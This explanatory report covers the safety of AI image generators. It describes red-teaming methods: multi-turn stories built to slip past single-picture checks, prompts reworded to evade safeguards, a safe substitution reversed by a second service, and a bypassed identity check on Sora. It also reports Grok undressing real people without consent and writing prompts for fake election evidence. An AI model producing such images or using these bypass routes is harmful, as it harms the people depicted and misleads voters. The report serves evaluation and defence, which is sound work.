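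The word list did best in these results, but the team had written it for this set of prompts, and a request for two people to hug contains no word to block. The image filters also worked well only on certain kinds of prompts. One cut the success rate of explicit sexual prompts from 98% to 17% but had almost no effect on prompts for political figures, which still succeeded 91% of the time.

T2I-RiskyPrompt also found that stronger models tended to produce risky pictures more often, with rates from 77% for PixArt to 92% for Stable Diffusion 3. Part of that difference arose because the researchers tried the prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those that failed to produce the intended content. This selection raised Stable Diffusion 3's rate. A fair comparison would choose prompts using models outside the test.

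### What newer tests add

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that develops over several turns, using a Nazi children's book from 1936 as a historical example. One picture shows a prosperous couple consulting a thin Jewish lawyer, and a later one shows the couple poor and the lawyer fat and rich. The antisemitic accusation comes from the contrast between the two pictures.

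The team wrote 55 stories of this kind, in which every request looked ordinary. Each story had versions in two languages and three visual styles, and the team tried every version three times on each of five models, for 990 sessions per model. Two people labelled each finished set of pictures. They agreed 95.2% of the time, and a third person settled the rest.

GPT Image 2 failed to complete 6.2% of its sessions, and 99.0% of the stories it completed were hateful, so about 93% of all its sessions produced a hateful story. The figure for Gemini 3.1 Image was about 94%. The researchers had designed these stories to pass checks on single pictures, so the rates don't predict how often ordinary users would make such material.

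This test also shows why a model's ability should be measured separately from its safety. GPT Image 1.5 appeared safer than its successor, GPT Image 2, because only 82.9% of its completed stories were hateful. The rate was 99.0% in English but 66.1% in Chinese. Leng and colleagues found that the model often garbled the Chinese writing in signs and speech bubbles, so the hateful message was lost. GPT Image 2 could write Chinese properly, and the difference between the languages disappeared.

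For each hateful story, the team made a harmless version with similar people and settings to test whether a detector recognises the hateful meaning or just reacts to the subjects. When the best existing detector examined finished sets of pictures, it found 67.5% of the hateful ones and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless ones. When the same AI model instead read all the user's prompts so far at every turn, it stopped 97.3% of the hateful sessions and wrongly stopped 2 of 110 harmless ones. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) uses the same kind of harmless comparison for sets of pictures, with 287 unsafe sets and 287 safe ones in its main test.

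In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing services consider both the picture and the instruction. They paired 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with the same nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, some asked the service to hide sensitive details, and some asked for something harmful.

Google's service blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's blocked 81.6%. Whether the picture was safe or unsafe made almost no difference to these decisions. For example, Google's service allowed 13.1% of harmful instructions for safe pictures and 12.7% for unsafe ones. When the instructions were neutral, the two services blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of edits to unsafe pictures. Whether they should block more is debatable, since brightening a violent news photograph may do no new harm.

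The services also blocked about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture less harmful, for example by blurring it. A tester who counted every refusal as a success would have scored these mistakes as correct.

Yang and colleagues also compared Alibaba's hosted editor with the open model behind it. The hosted service blocked 6.8% of requests and the open model blocked none, which isolates the effect of the checks around the model. The study is limited here mainly because it recorded whether a service returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful, and because it had no cases where a safe picture and a safe instruction combine into something harmful. It also tested older Google and OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1 Mini.

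### A test plan for two photographs

Suppose a company wants to know whether an image service will turn two portraits into a false news photograph. The tester first uses the service's own rules to write down a forbidden result, such as a realistic picture of a politician embracing a convicted criminal the politician has never met.

The tester collects 100 such pairs and 100 control pairs of adult volunteers who have agreed to appear in test pictures. The portraits should be similar in age, pose and lighting. The tester submits the same requests for both groups, so the controls show whether the model can draw two given people embracing and how often the service blocks a legitimate request.

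The test uses four kinds of request for each pair: a written description, an edit to a photograph of one person, two portraits with a one-line prompt, and a conversation over several turns. The people and the intended result stay the same in all four.

**Repeats.** The tester sends every request five times, with new starting noise and ordinary variations in wording, for a total of 200 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 requests. These would cost about $156 at the $0.039 per picture that Yang and colleagues list for Google's older model. The human checks would probably cost more. The tester should get the provider's agreement beforehand, because hundreds of hostile requests could get the account suspended.

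**Outcomes.** The tester records refusals, technical errors, failed attempts, safe alternatives and forbidden pictures separately. A safe alternative needs its own category because someone might be able to reverse the change with another service. The following invented results show why one attack success rate is not enough:

| Result per 100 requests | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the politician pair | 72 | 3 |
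| Drew something else | 8 | 77 |
| Drew the forbidden embrace | 20 | 20 |
| Drew the embrace for a volunteer pair | 92 | 21 |

Both services have an attack success rate of 20%. Service A can draw embraces well but usually refuses the forbidden ones. Service B rarely refuses but can seldom draw an embrace, so its rate could rise sharply if its next model draws them better.

The judges are three AI models from different developers, none of them the company under test. They examine the input portraits, the prompt and the resulting picture, and assess separately whether the picture does what the user asked and whether it breaks the written rule.

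Human reviewers should check the pictures that the judges passed as well as those they flagged. Suppose 500 requests with two politicians' portraits produce 300 pictures, and the judges flag 100 of them. Reviewers confirm 90 of those. They then check a random 100 of the other 200 pictures and find five that the judges missed, which suggests the judges missed about ten among the 200. The corrected total is about 100 forbidden pictures from 500 requests, or 20%. Two people should review each picture independently, without knowing the judges' verdicts.

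**Confidence interval.** Five attempts with the same pair of people are not five independent cases. If *n* pairs each have *m* attempts, and ρ is the correlation between attempts with the same pair, the effective number of cases is

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 100 pairs, five attempts per pair and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 500/3, or about 167. The 95% confidence interval around 20% is then roughly 14% to 26%. Treating all 500 attempts as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of 16.5% to 23.5%. Adding new pairs is more useful than making more attempts with these 100, because even unlimited attempts would be equivalent to only 200 independent cases.

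The tester can estimate the interval without knowing ρ. Software draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate using all the attempts for each chosen pair. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Repeating the human correction in every round includes its uncertainty in the interval too. If none of the 100 pairs produces a forbidden picture, the share of similar pairs that would do so in five attempts could still be as high as 3%.

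The tester should record the date and settings with the results and rerun the test whenever the provider changes the model or its checks. For a video service, the judges also need the whole clip and its sound.

This plan works for politicians, whose faces a service may recognise, but not for private people, because a service that accepts the volunteers' portraits will also accept portraits of people who never agreed. For private people, the tester has to check whether the service asks for evidence of consent, as Google does for its avatars.

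## Protecting real people from sexual images and unwanted likenesses

A service may recognise a politician's face, but it has no record of whether a private person agreed to appear in a picture requested by a stranger. The best-documented failure to protect such people involved Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users can mention Grok's account in a post on X to ask a question or request an image. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users asked it to undress people, mostly women, in photographs on the site, and it posted the results publicly.

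### How the Grok affair unfolded

xAI had let users make nude images on Grok's own website since August 2025, and requests to undress people on X increased through December, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. On 29 December X gave its users a feature that altered real photographs in one step, The Independent reported. Two days later Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine.

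X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January, or 8 January according to the New York Times. This cut the number of images, but anyone who paid could still make them. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January. On 14 January X introduced further limits to stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that about half of Grok's images in late December showed people in minimal clothing, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. X could evidently have prevented much of the abuse with measures that took it about two weeks to introduce.

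The limits had large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that they didn't cover Grok's app or website, which still produced sexual images in private, and that Grok's account on X still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress him in photographs for free, and the website didn't require an account, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*.

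Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They told it that the people had not consented, and in some cases that they were victims of abuse. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok made sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The samples are small enough that the fall could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same prompts, so existing technology could refuse such requests.

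Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that Wired still found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June 2026, and that people were openly sharing guides to getting around the limits.

### Three measurements

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made the largest estimate. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted and used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones. The New York Times ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and another to find sexual content, and staff checked a selection. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the original AI Forensics study, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and a separate set of 20,000 images.

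| | CCDH | New York Times | AI Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Sexual poses or situations, underwear, swimwear or similar clothing, sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal clothing, such as underwear or bikinis |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

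The results agree more closely than the headline figures suggest. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal clothing in Bouchaud's set, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way, close to the New York Times' 41%. CCDH also counted men and children, and its definition covered sexual poses as well as clothing. A fourth count, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over a single day on 5–6 January, according to TechSpot. The New York Times' total works out at about 8,300 an hour.

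The figures for children are less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each sampled image therefore stands for about 231 on X. For a rare event, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the 95% interval is

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 101 ± 20

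Multiplying by 231 gives a range of about 18,800 to 27,900. The error is about 19% in either direction, compared with 1% for the estimate of 3 million, which is based on 12,995 sampled images.

This interval covers only sampling error. Mistakes about age could matter just as much, because so few of the sexualised images showed children. If the classification wrongly added 0.1% of the other 19,899 images to the count, it would create 20 false cases, as many as the sampling error. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range. CCDH also counted children in swimwear, and some of those pictures may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. Bouchaud checked the apparent minors in the AI Forensics set by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in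 minimal clothing, mostly from before the peak.

None of the studies could establish how many of the people had consented. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures made from text alone. Some users may also have asked for pictures of themselves. The best indirect evidence comes from Bouchaud's 50,000 posts, where 97.5% of the replies that mentioned Grok came from someone other than the author of the original post. But only about a quarter of the posts, or somewhat more, requested an image, and a person who replies to a friend's photograph may have permission.

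*Grok'd*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 abusive requests and found that 72% concerned images of women. CIR selected only abusive requests, so its sample can't show how common abuse was among all requests. This limitation doesn't cast doubt on the harm, because women protested publicly about pictures of themselves, and in Reuters tests, telling Grok explicitly that the person had not consented often made no difference.

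### What made the abuse so easy

With most image editors, a user has to save a stranger's photograph and upload it. On X, anyone could reply to the photograph with a few words, and Grok would alter it and post the result in the same conversation, where the person in the picture and her followers could see it. A standalone chatbot normally shows an image only to the user, who decides whether to share it. X could have kept that step, and honest users would only have had to press one more button. The company had some commercial reason not to. Its head of product said on 6 January, without mentioning the images, that X had just had its highest engagement ever.

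The checks on requests were weak too. AI Forensics notes that plain requests to put a woman in a bikini worked, so users didn't need to disguise them. A classifier that received the photograph and the text together should have caught most of these requests.

Checking the result on its own is harder, because a picture of an adult in a bikini is usually harmless. A provider can instead compare the result with the source. If a real person is wearing a coat in the source and underwear in the result, the edit has undressed them, regardless of the prompt's wording. The comparison would miss some abuse. AI Forensics gives the example of removing a Muslim woman's hijab, which humiliates her without exposing anything a nudity classifier would detect.

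Public posting also made removal difficult. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X. Even after X removed a post, the image could still be opened at its direct web address, so anyone running a similar service has to delete the file as well as the post.

### Blocking edits of real people

The strictest rule is to refuse any edit to a photograph of a recognisable person. It would have stopped most of the abuse on X and also most other uses of the feature, since 94% of the images in Bouchaud's set contained a person. Users could no longer restore a damaged wedding photograph, remove a stranger from a holiday picture or try on glasses. Enforcing the rule would also require distinguishing real faces from generated ones, which gets harder as generators improve.

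A narrower rule blocks only edits that sexualise people or remove their clothes. It allows nearly all ordinary editing, but it affects medical teachers and swimwear shops, which may want to show a consenting model in a different product. Such businesses could have verified accounts, with a signed release for each model. Verification takes staff time and leaves the provider with sensitive documents to protect. Payment alone is a poor substitute because, although it may help investigators identify a user, the provider learns nothing from it about the person in the photograph.

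### Consent recordings and Sora 2

OpenAI's Sora app, which ran on the Sora 2 video model until it closed in April 2026, used a system based on consent. At launch, it blocked videos of living people unless they had created a "cameo", a likeness based on a short recording of their face and voice. The recording was also meant to confirm that the person shown had made it themselves. Each user chose who could use their likeness: nobody else, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could see every video that included it, even other people's drafts, and could delete a video or withdraw permission.

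Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, reported in October 2025 that it had got past the identity check within 24 hours of the launch, using public footage of well-known people to enroll as them. Google asks users to read random numbers aloud when they create an avatar, which makes old recordings less useful, but an impostor may still be able to pass by using software that animates a face and clones a voice in real time.

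The actor Bryan Cranston's face and voice appeared in Sora videos without his consent, and OpenAI strengthened its protections after he complained to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. OpenAI had exempted historical figures from the consent rule. After users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him at his estate's request and let representatives of other recently deceased public figures opt out. Families therefore had to discover the videos first and then opt out.

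Permission could also be too broad. Some users who had opened their likeness to everyone found that strangers had put them in fetish videos. OpenAI then let people add written restrictions, such as a ban on political videos, but users have to anticipate each unwanted scene. Requiring users to approve every finished video of themselves would avoid this problem, but it would slow down group jokes and force popular users to review many requests.

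Requiring a consent recording from everyone pictured rules out images of relatives who have died, and it is impractical for a family photograph of forty people. A provider could allow mild edits without a recording and require one for speech, intimacy or nudity. It would then need a classifier to decide which rule applies, and the classifier would sometimes be wrong.

### Estimating age

An age estimator predicts how old a person looks, so a service can refuse to sexualise anyone who might be a child. Its cost falls mainly on young adults. Suppose its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years. To catch 95% of 17-year-olds, the service must refuse everyone who appears younger than about

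17 + 1.645 × 4 ≈ 23.6 years

At that setting, the service would wrongly refuse about 81% of 20-year-olds, 36% of 25-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds. The women in Bouchaud's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, in the range where such an estimator would make many mistakes.

The harm from blocking too much depends on what the age estimate controls. Wrongly refusing an adult character in sexual fiction does little harm, but blocking every picture of a child in swimwear stops parents from editing their beach photographs. Age estimation also doesn't protect adults who haven't consented, so it can supplement a ban on sexualising real people but can't replace it.

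### Matching known images

A provider can also compare pictures with the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abusive images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. Many systems use hashes that change little when someone resizes or recompresses the file. StopNCII.org lets adults create a hash on their own device, so they don't have to send the picture to anyone. Participating companies can then block copies.

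X already used StopNCII's list before the Grok affair, according to AI Forensics. The list couldn't stop the first publication of an image that Grok had just made, because no list contained that image yet. Matching is better at stopping a reported image from reappearing. A provider can improve matching by adding each removed output to its own list, and by checking uploads so that nobody can use a known abusive image as the source for another.

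Blocking listed images probably has little effect on legitimate use, because few honest users need to upload one. But someone may report a picture that isn't intimate, or one of a different person, and the company that receives the fingerprint can't detect the error from it, so users need a way to appeal. Matching faces instead of files would find new fakes of people who had registered, but the provider would have to scan everyone else's faces too and keep a database of biometric data.

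### What the law requires

#### People who make or share the images

Sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, was already illegal in Britain. Since 6 February 2026, creating or requesting them has also been illegal, according to Ofcom (2026), the country's online safety regulator. A user who asks a chatbot for such an image can therefore commit an offence even if nobody else sees it.

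The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such images, whether real or generated. It covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures from Grok probably fall outside it. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sexually explicit deepfakes by June 2027, but only when someone makes them accessible to the public. AI Forensics argues against this condition, because chatbots' "share" features can make a conversation searchable and accessible even if nobody posts it on a platform.

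#### Platforms that host them

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) reports that British rules now set the same deadline, while the EU has no fixed one. A deadline helps victims who know about an image, but a generator can produce many more images in that time. At its January rate, Grok would have posted about 400,000 sexualised images of women in 48 hours.

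Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October, lists the case as still open, with no findings against X. Ofcom has narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content, which include assessing the risk of intimate image abuse, preventing users from encountering it and removing it swiftly. Ofcom set aside the duties on protecting children from pornography after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see age-restricted material. It plans another update by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must let X respond before it can impose a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

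Ofcom's codes of practice recommend complaint systems that are easy to find, well-staffed moderation teams and swift removal (Ofcom, 2026). In June 2025 the regulator also proposed hash matching for intimate images. It has much weaker powers over chatbots, because the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless the image is pornographic or users can share it with one another on the service. Ofcom therefore said in February that it couldn't investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. The service was still producing them after X had restricted the Grok account.

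The European Commission began investigating X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. It had not reached a decision by early December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new rules when it has yet to enforce those in the Act.

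#### Companies that supply the tools

The EU added a ban on undressing tools to its AI Act, effective 2 December 2026. The Act prohibits systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The text, quoted in Jarovsky (2026), *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", so a setting that lets everyone use a person's likeness would probably not be enough.

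The ban covers sites that advertise undressing. It also covers a general image editor if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A company with a product like Grok therefore has good reason to keep records of its tests, complaints and fixes. How the rule applies to downloadable models depends partly on what counts as a significant modification.

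Like the American law, the ban may miss many of the pictures the three studies counted, because swimwear can cover the intimate parts. The ban also exempts edits that don't increase how exposed those parts are. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. An undressing site with a turnover of €1 million could therefore be fined at most €70,000. Britain has gone further by using criminal law. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives police guidance on new offences that cover these tools.

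Small sites abroad are hard to reach with either approach. On the afternoon the EU ban began, nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still available there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The tenth, which appeared to be gone, was governed by Estonian law. The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU.

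Regulators may have more success with the companies that lead users to these sites. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to sexual deepfakes. That total includes old search results for pages that no longer exist. Manipulated sexual images of eight women were still online, and pages about 22 members placed their portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. The researchers want search engines to drop seized sites automatically, and app stores, payment companies and web hosts to check whom they serve. The European Commission has begun by asking Google Search, Google Play, Apple's App Store and Meta what they do to stop these tools from spreading, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

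## Judging the risk of false evidence and fraud

A generated picture can harm people who don't appear in it if somebody accepts it as evidence. A voter may conclude that officials threw ballots away, or a bank's software may open an account for a person who doesn't exist. The risk depends on how many people the fake has to convince, and for how long. To change an election result, it would usually have to persuade thousands of voters while journalists and opponents try to expose it. A fraudster may need to convince only one employee, and only until a bank transfer goes through.

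### Election fakes in 2026

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 for its report *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* Researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and presented six chatbots with false claims, such as claims that voting machines had been rigged. All six chatbots disputed every claim, even under repeated questioning. However, half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the report's co-author Lawrence Norden. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, also found that chatbots rarely endorse such claims, with none of their six models affirming disputed claims more than 4% of the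 time.

The results for pictures, video and sound were much worse. The Brennan researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. Every tool the researchers tried then produced convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes fakes showing a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden told Hendrix that the tools often added persuasive details nobody had requested, such as government seals and the names or faces of real officials.

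A chatbot can compare a written claim with years of published fact-checks, but a prompt for a picture often makes no claim. The false claim may be in a caption that the provider never sees, such as one that presents a photorealistic image of paper in a rubbish bin as evidence of stolen votes.

The Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators in October, shortly before the midterm elections. Ahmed reports these changes:

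| Product | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
| ChatGPT's fast mode | Removed the "fictional" label that the slower mode had insisted on for a fake memo | Drew a cartoon of the memo; the slower mode refused |
| Gemini | Put a visible mark on its pictures | Left out the visible mark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

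*Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concludes that only one company made real safety improvements. The title overstates these examples, since ChatGPT became safer. The Meta AI result is also weak evidence of a change in policy. If a tool randomly refused a prompt half the time, a tester who tried it once in April and once in October would have a 25% chance of seeing a refusal followed by a success.

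### Undoing a safe substitution

Some tools did only part of what the researchers asked. When asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from Runway, a video and image company, drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back at their request.

This is a combined-input failure across two companies. Runway received the suspicious request but returned a harmless picture. Gemini received that harmless picture and an instruction that many honest users might give, such as an illustrator making a guide to postal voting. Neither company's records contained both the original request and the finished fake, so someone reviewing either account might find nothing wrong.

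The substitution failed because Runway had already produced a realistic person, a plausible place and a suspicious action, so Gemini had to change only one small object. A cartoon gives a forger less to build on. Another service might turn it into a photograph, but it would have to generate nearly all the realistic detail itself, and its own checks might also recognise the scene. A label reading "fictional" offers almost no protection if an image editor will erase it.

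Before release, a provider can test whether other services will restore the forbidden detail to its safe alternatives by sending them the alternatives with short, ordinary editing instructions. Even if three editors each restored the detail only 30% of the time, and did so independently, a forger who tried all three would succeed about 66% of the time. If most of the alternatives are that easy to reverse, the provider should refuse those requests outright, although honest users would then get nothing.

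### The 41% figure from 2024

Before the 2024 U.S. presidential election, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) reported that image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of test runs. Its researchers tried 40 prompts on each of four tools, first as written and then reworded to get past the safeguards. A run counted toward the 41% if either version produced a picture that matched the basic request and that at least two of three researchers considered realistic and misleading.

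| Tool | All prompts | Voting | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 28% | 55% | 0% |

*DreamStudio's rate for candidates follows from its other two rates.*

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every candidate picture but failed on more than half of the voting prompts. A filter can look for a famous name or face, which a request for a picture of a ballot box doesn't contain. DreamStudio rarely refused a prompt, but it scored better than two rivals because so many of its pictures contained obvious errors. Such errors no longer offer much protection. Norden said lettering, which might have exposed a fake a couple of years ago, is now very convincing.

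The 41% figure can't serve as a baseline for 2026 because the Brennan Center tested different products, used prompts written by a chatbot, and included video, sound and official-looking documents. Norden also gave no rate, saying only that each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive results.

There is better evidence that some companies relaxed their rules on public figures. In October 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center asked six generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. Grok drew all of them, Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025). Google had just begun to allow realistic pictures of figures such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump. People were already requesting such pictures in the month before the 2024 election, when OpenAI rejected more than 250,000 requests for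 pictures of the main candidates (Greene et al., 2025). That count includes jokes and harmless portraits, and leaves out any requests that got through.

### How well viewers spot fakes

Viewers trying to tell generated images and video from real ones do only a little better than guessing in most of the recent experiments. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed American adults silent clips of everyday scenes, half real and half from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) used film scenes, historical footage and nature. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) deliberately used difficult pictures. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary people with "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional memory for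 faces.

| Study | Material | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | 18 videos each, from a set of 42 | 973 | 62.5% correct |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 36 videos | 87 | 60% correct |
| Pavão | 20 images per session, from a set of 120 | 165 | 54% correct |
| Gray and colleagues | Faces from StyleGAN3, an older generator | 186 without training | Ordinary people spotted 30–31% of the fakes; super-recognisers spotted 41% |

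*Guessing would give 50% correct in the first three studies.*

In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers recognized as AI-generated 79% of the clips that animated a still picture but only 43% of those made from text alone. The gap may be due more to the models than to the two methods, because Google's Veo 3 made the text-only clips and other models made the rest. Viewers labelled 36% of real clips and 57% of generated ones as AI, so they answered "real" slightly more often than "AI". These averages don't support the team's claim that viewers generally tend to assume videos are artificial. Viewers did distrust real nature footage, which they identified correctly only about 48% of the time.

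People are also poor judges of their own ability. In the study by Xue and colleagues, the lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Some of this contrast is due to chance. Each person judged only 18 clips, so luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, compared with the 14 observed. Many people in the bottom group were probably unlucky rather than unusually bad. Overconfident people were also more willing to share clips they took to be real, though the study can't show that one caused the other.

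Outside an experiment, far fewer than half of the videos on a topic may be fake. Suppose 5% are fake, and a viewer performs like the average participant in the Xue study, who labelled 61.5% of generated clips and 36.5% of real ones as AI. Among 1,000 videos, the viewer would label about 31 fake videos and 347 real ones as AI, so about 92% of the videos labelled as AI would be real.

Training people to spot generated faces helps a little. Gray and colleagues spent about five minutes showing people typical errors, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth. Super-recognisers and other people both did significantly better afterwards, and by about the same amount, which suggests that super-recognisers' advantage comes from something other than noticing such errors. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a test with 184 people, short training raised accuracy by 3.69 percentage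 points. The trained group got better at spotting fakes but worse at recognising real faces, so part of the effect was increased suspicion. Training based on visible errors will also become less useful as generators stop making them.

Groups may be better than individuals at detecting AI-generated media. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum whose members examine suspicious pictures together. Unlike the participants in most experiments, they can also look for the original source. But a person on a video call with someone who appears to be their manager rarely has time to consult a forum.

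### Fakes that get past software

A fake video's false claim can spread further when AI tools repeat it. On 20 October 2026, an online video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The video was probably AI-generated, and researchers connected it to the Russia-linked group Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The next morning, Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim to people who asked about it.

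This is consistent with the Brennan Center's results, because its researchers used familiar claims that fact-checkers had answered many times, whereas there was almost no reliable information about the Talarico accusation in its first hours. The chatbots could also pick up the accusation from text about the video, without examining the video itself. A chatbot provider can reduce this risk by warning users when a claim is new and has few good sources.

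Banks and other companies use software to check customers' identities remotely. A customer typically photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. The software compares the two and looks for signs of a live person. A fraudster can hold a fake up to the camera or feed generated video into the app in place of the camera's signal. The second method avoids clues such as screen glare.

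Hong Kong police described a case in which criminals used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. Deepfakes fooled facial recognition at least 20 times. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly forged identity documents used to get past such checks. FinCEN didn't give a total for the losses.

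Forging a receipt takes less skill and doesn't require anyone's likeness. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, said AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. The figure covers only AppZen's customers and the forgeries its software caught. It also doesn't show that total fraud rose, because some employees may have switched from editing receipts by hand to generating them with AI.

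### Money lost to impersonation

The engineering company Arup suffered the best-documented loss. In early 2024 an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call and was reassured by recognising the officer and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

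In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore sent more than $499,000 after a similar call, but police in Singapore and Hong Kong intercepted the money. These few cases show that the method works, but not how common it is, because some companies keep such losses quiet and the most spectacular ones get the most attention.

Official totals usually cover a broader crime than fraud using generated video. The FBI recorded $2.77 billion in reported losses for 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect payments. That total includes frauds that used only email, so nobody can use it to calculate the share due to generated video.

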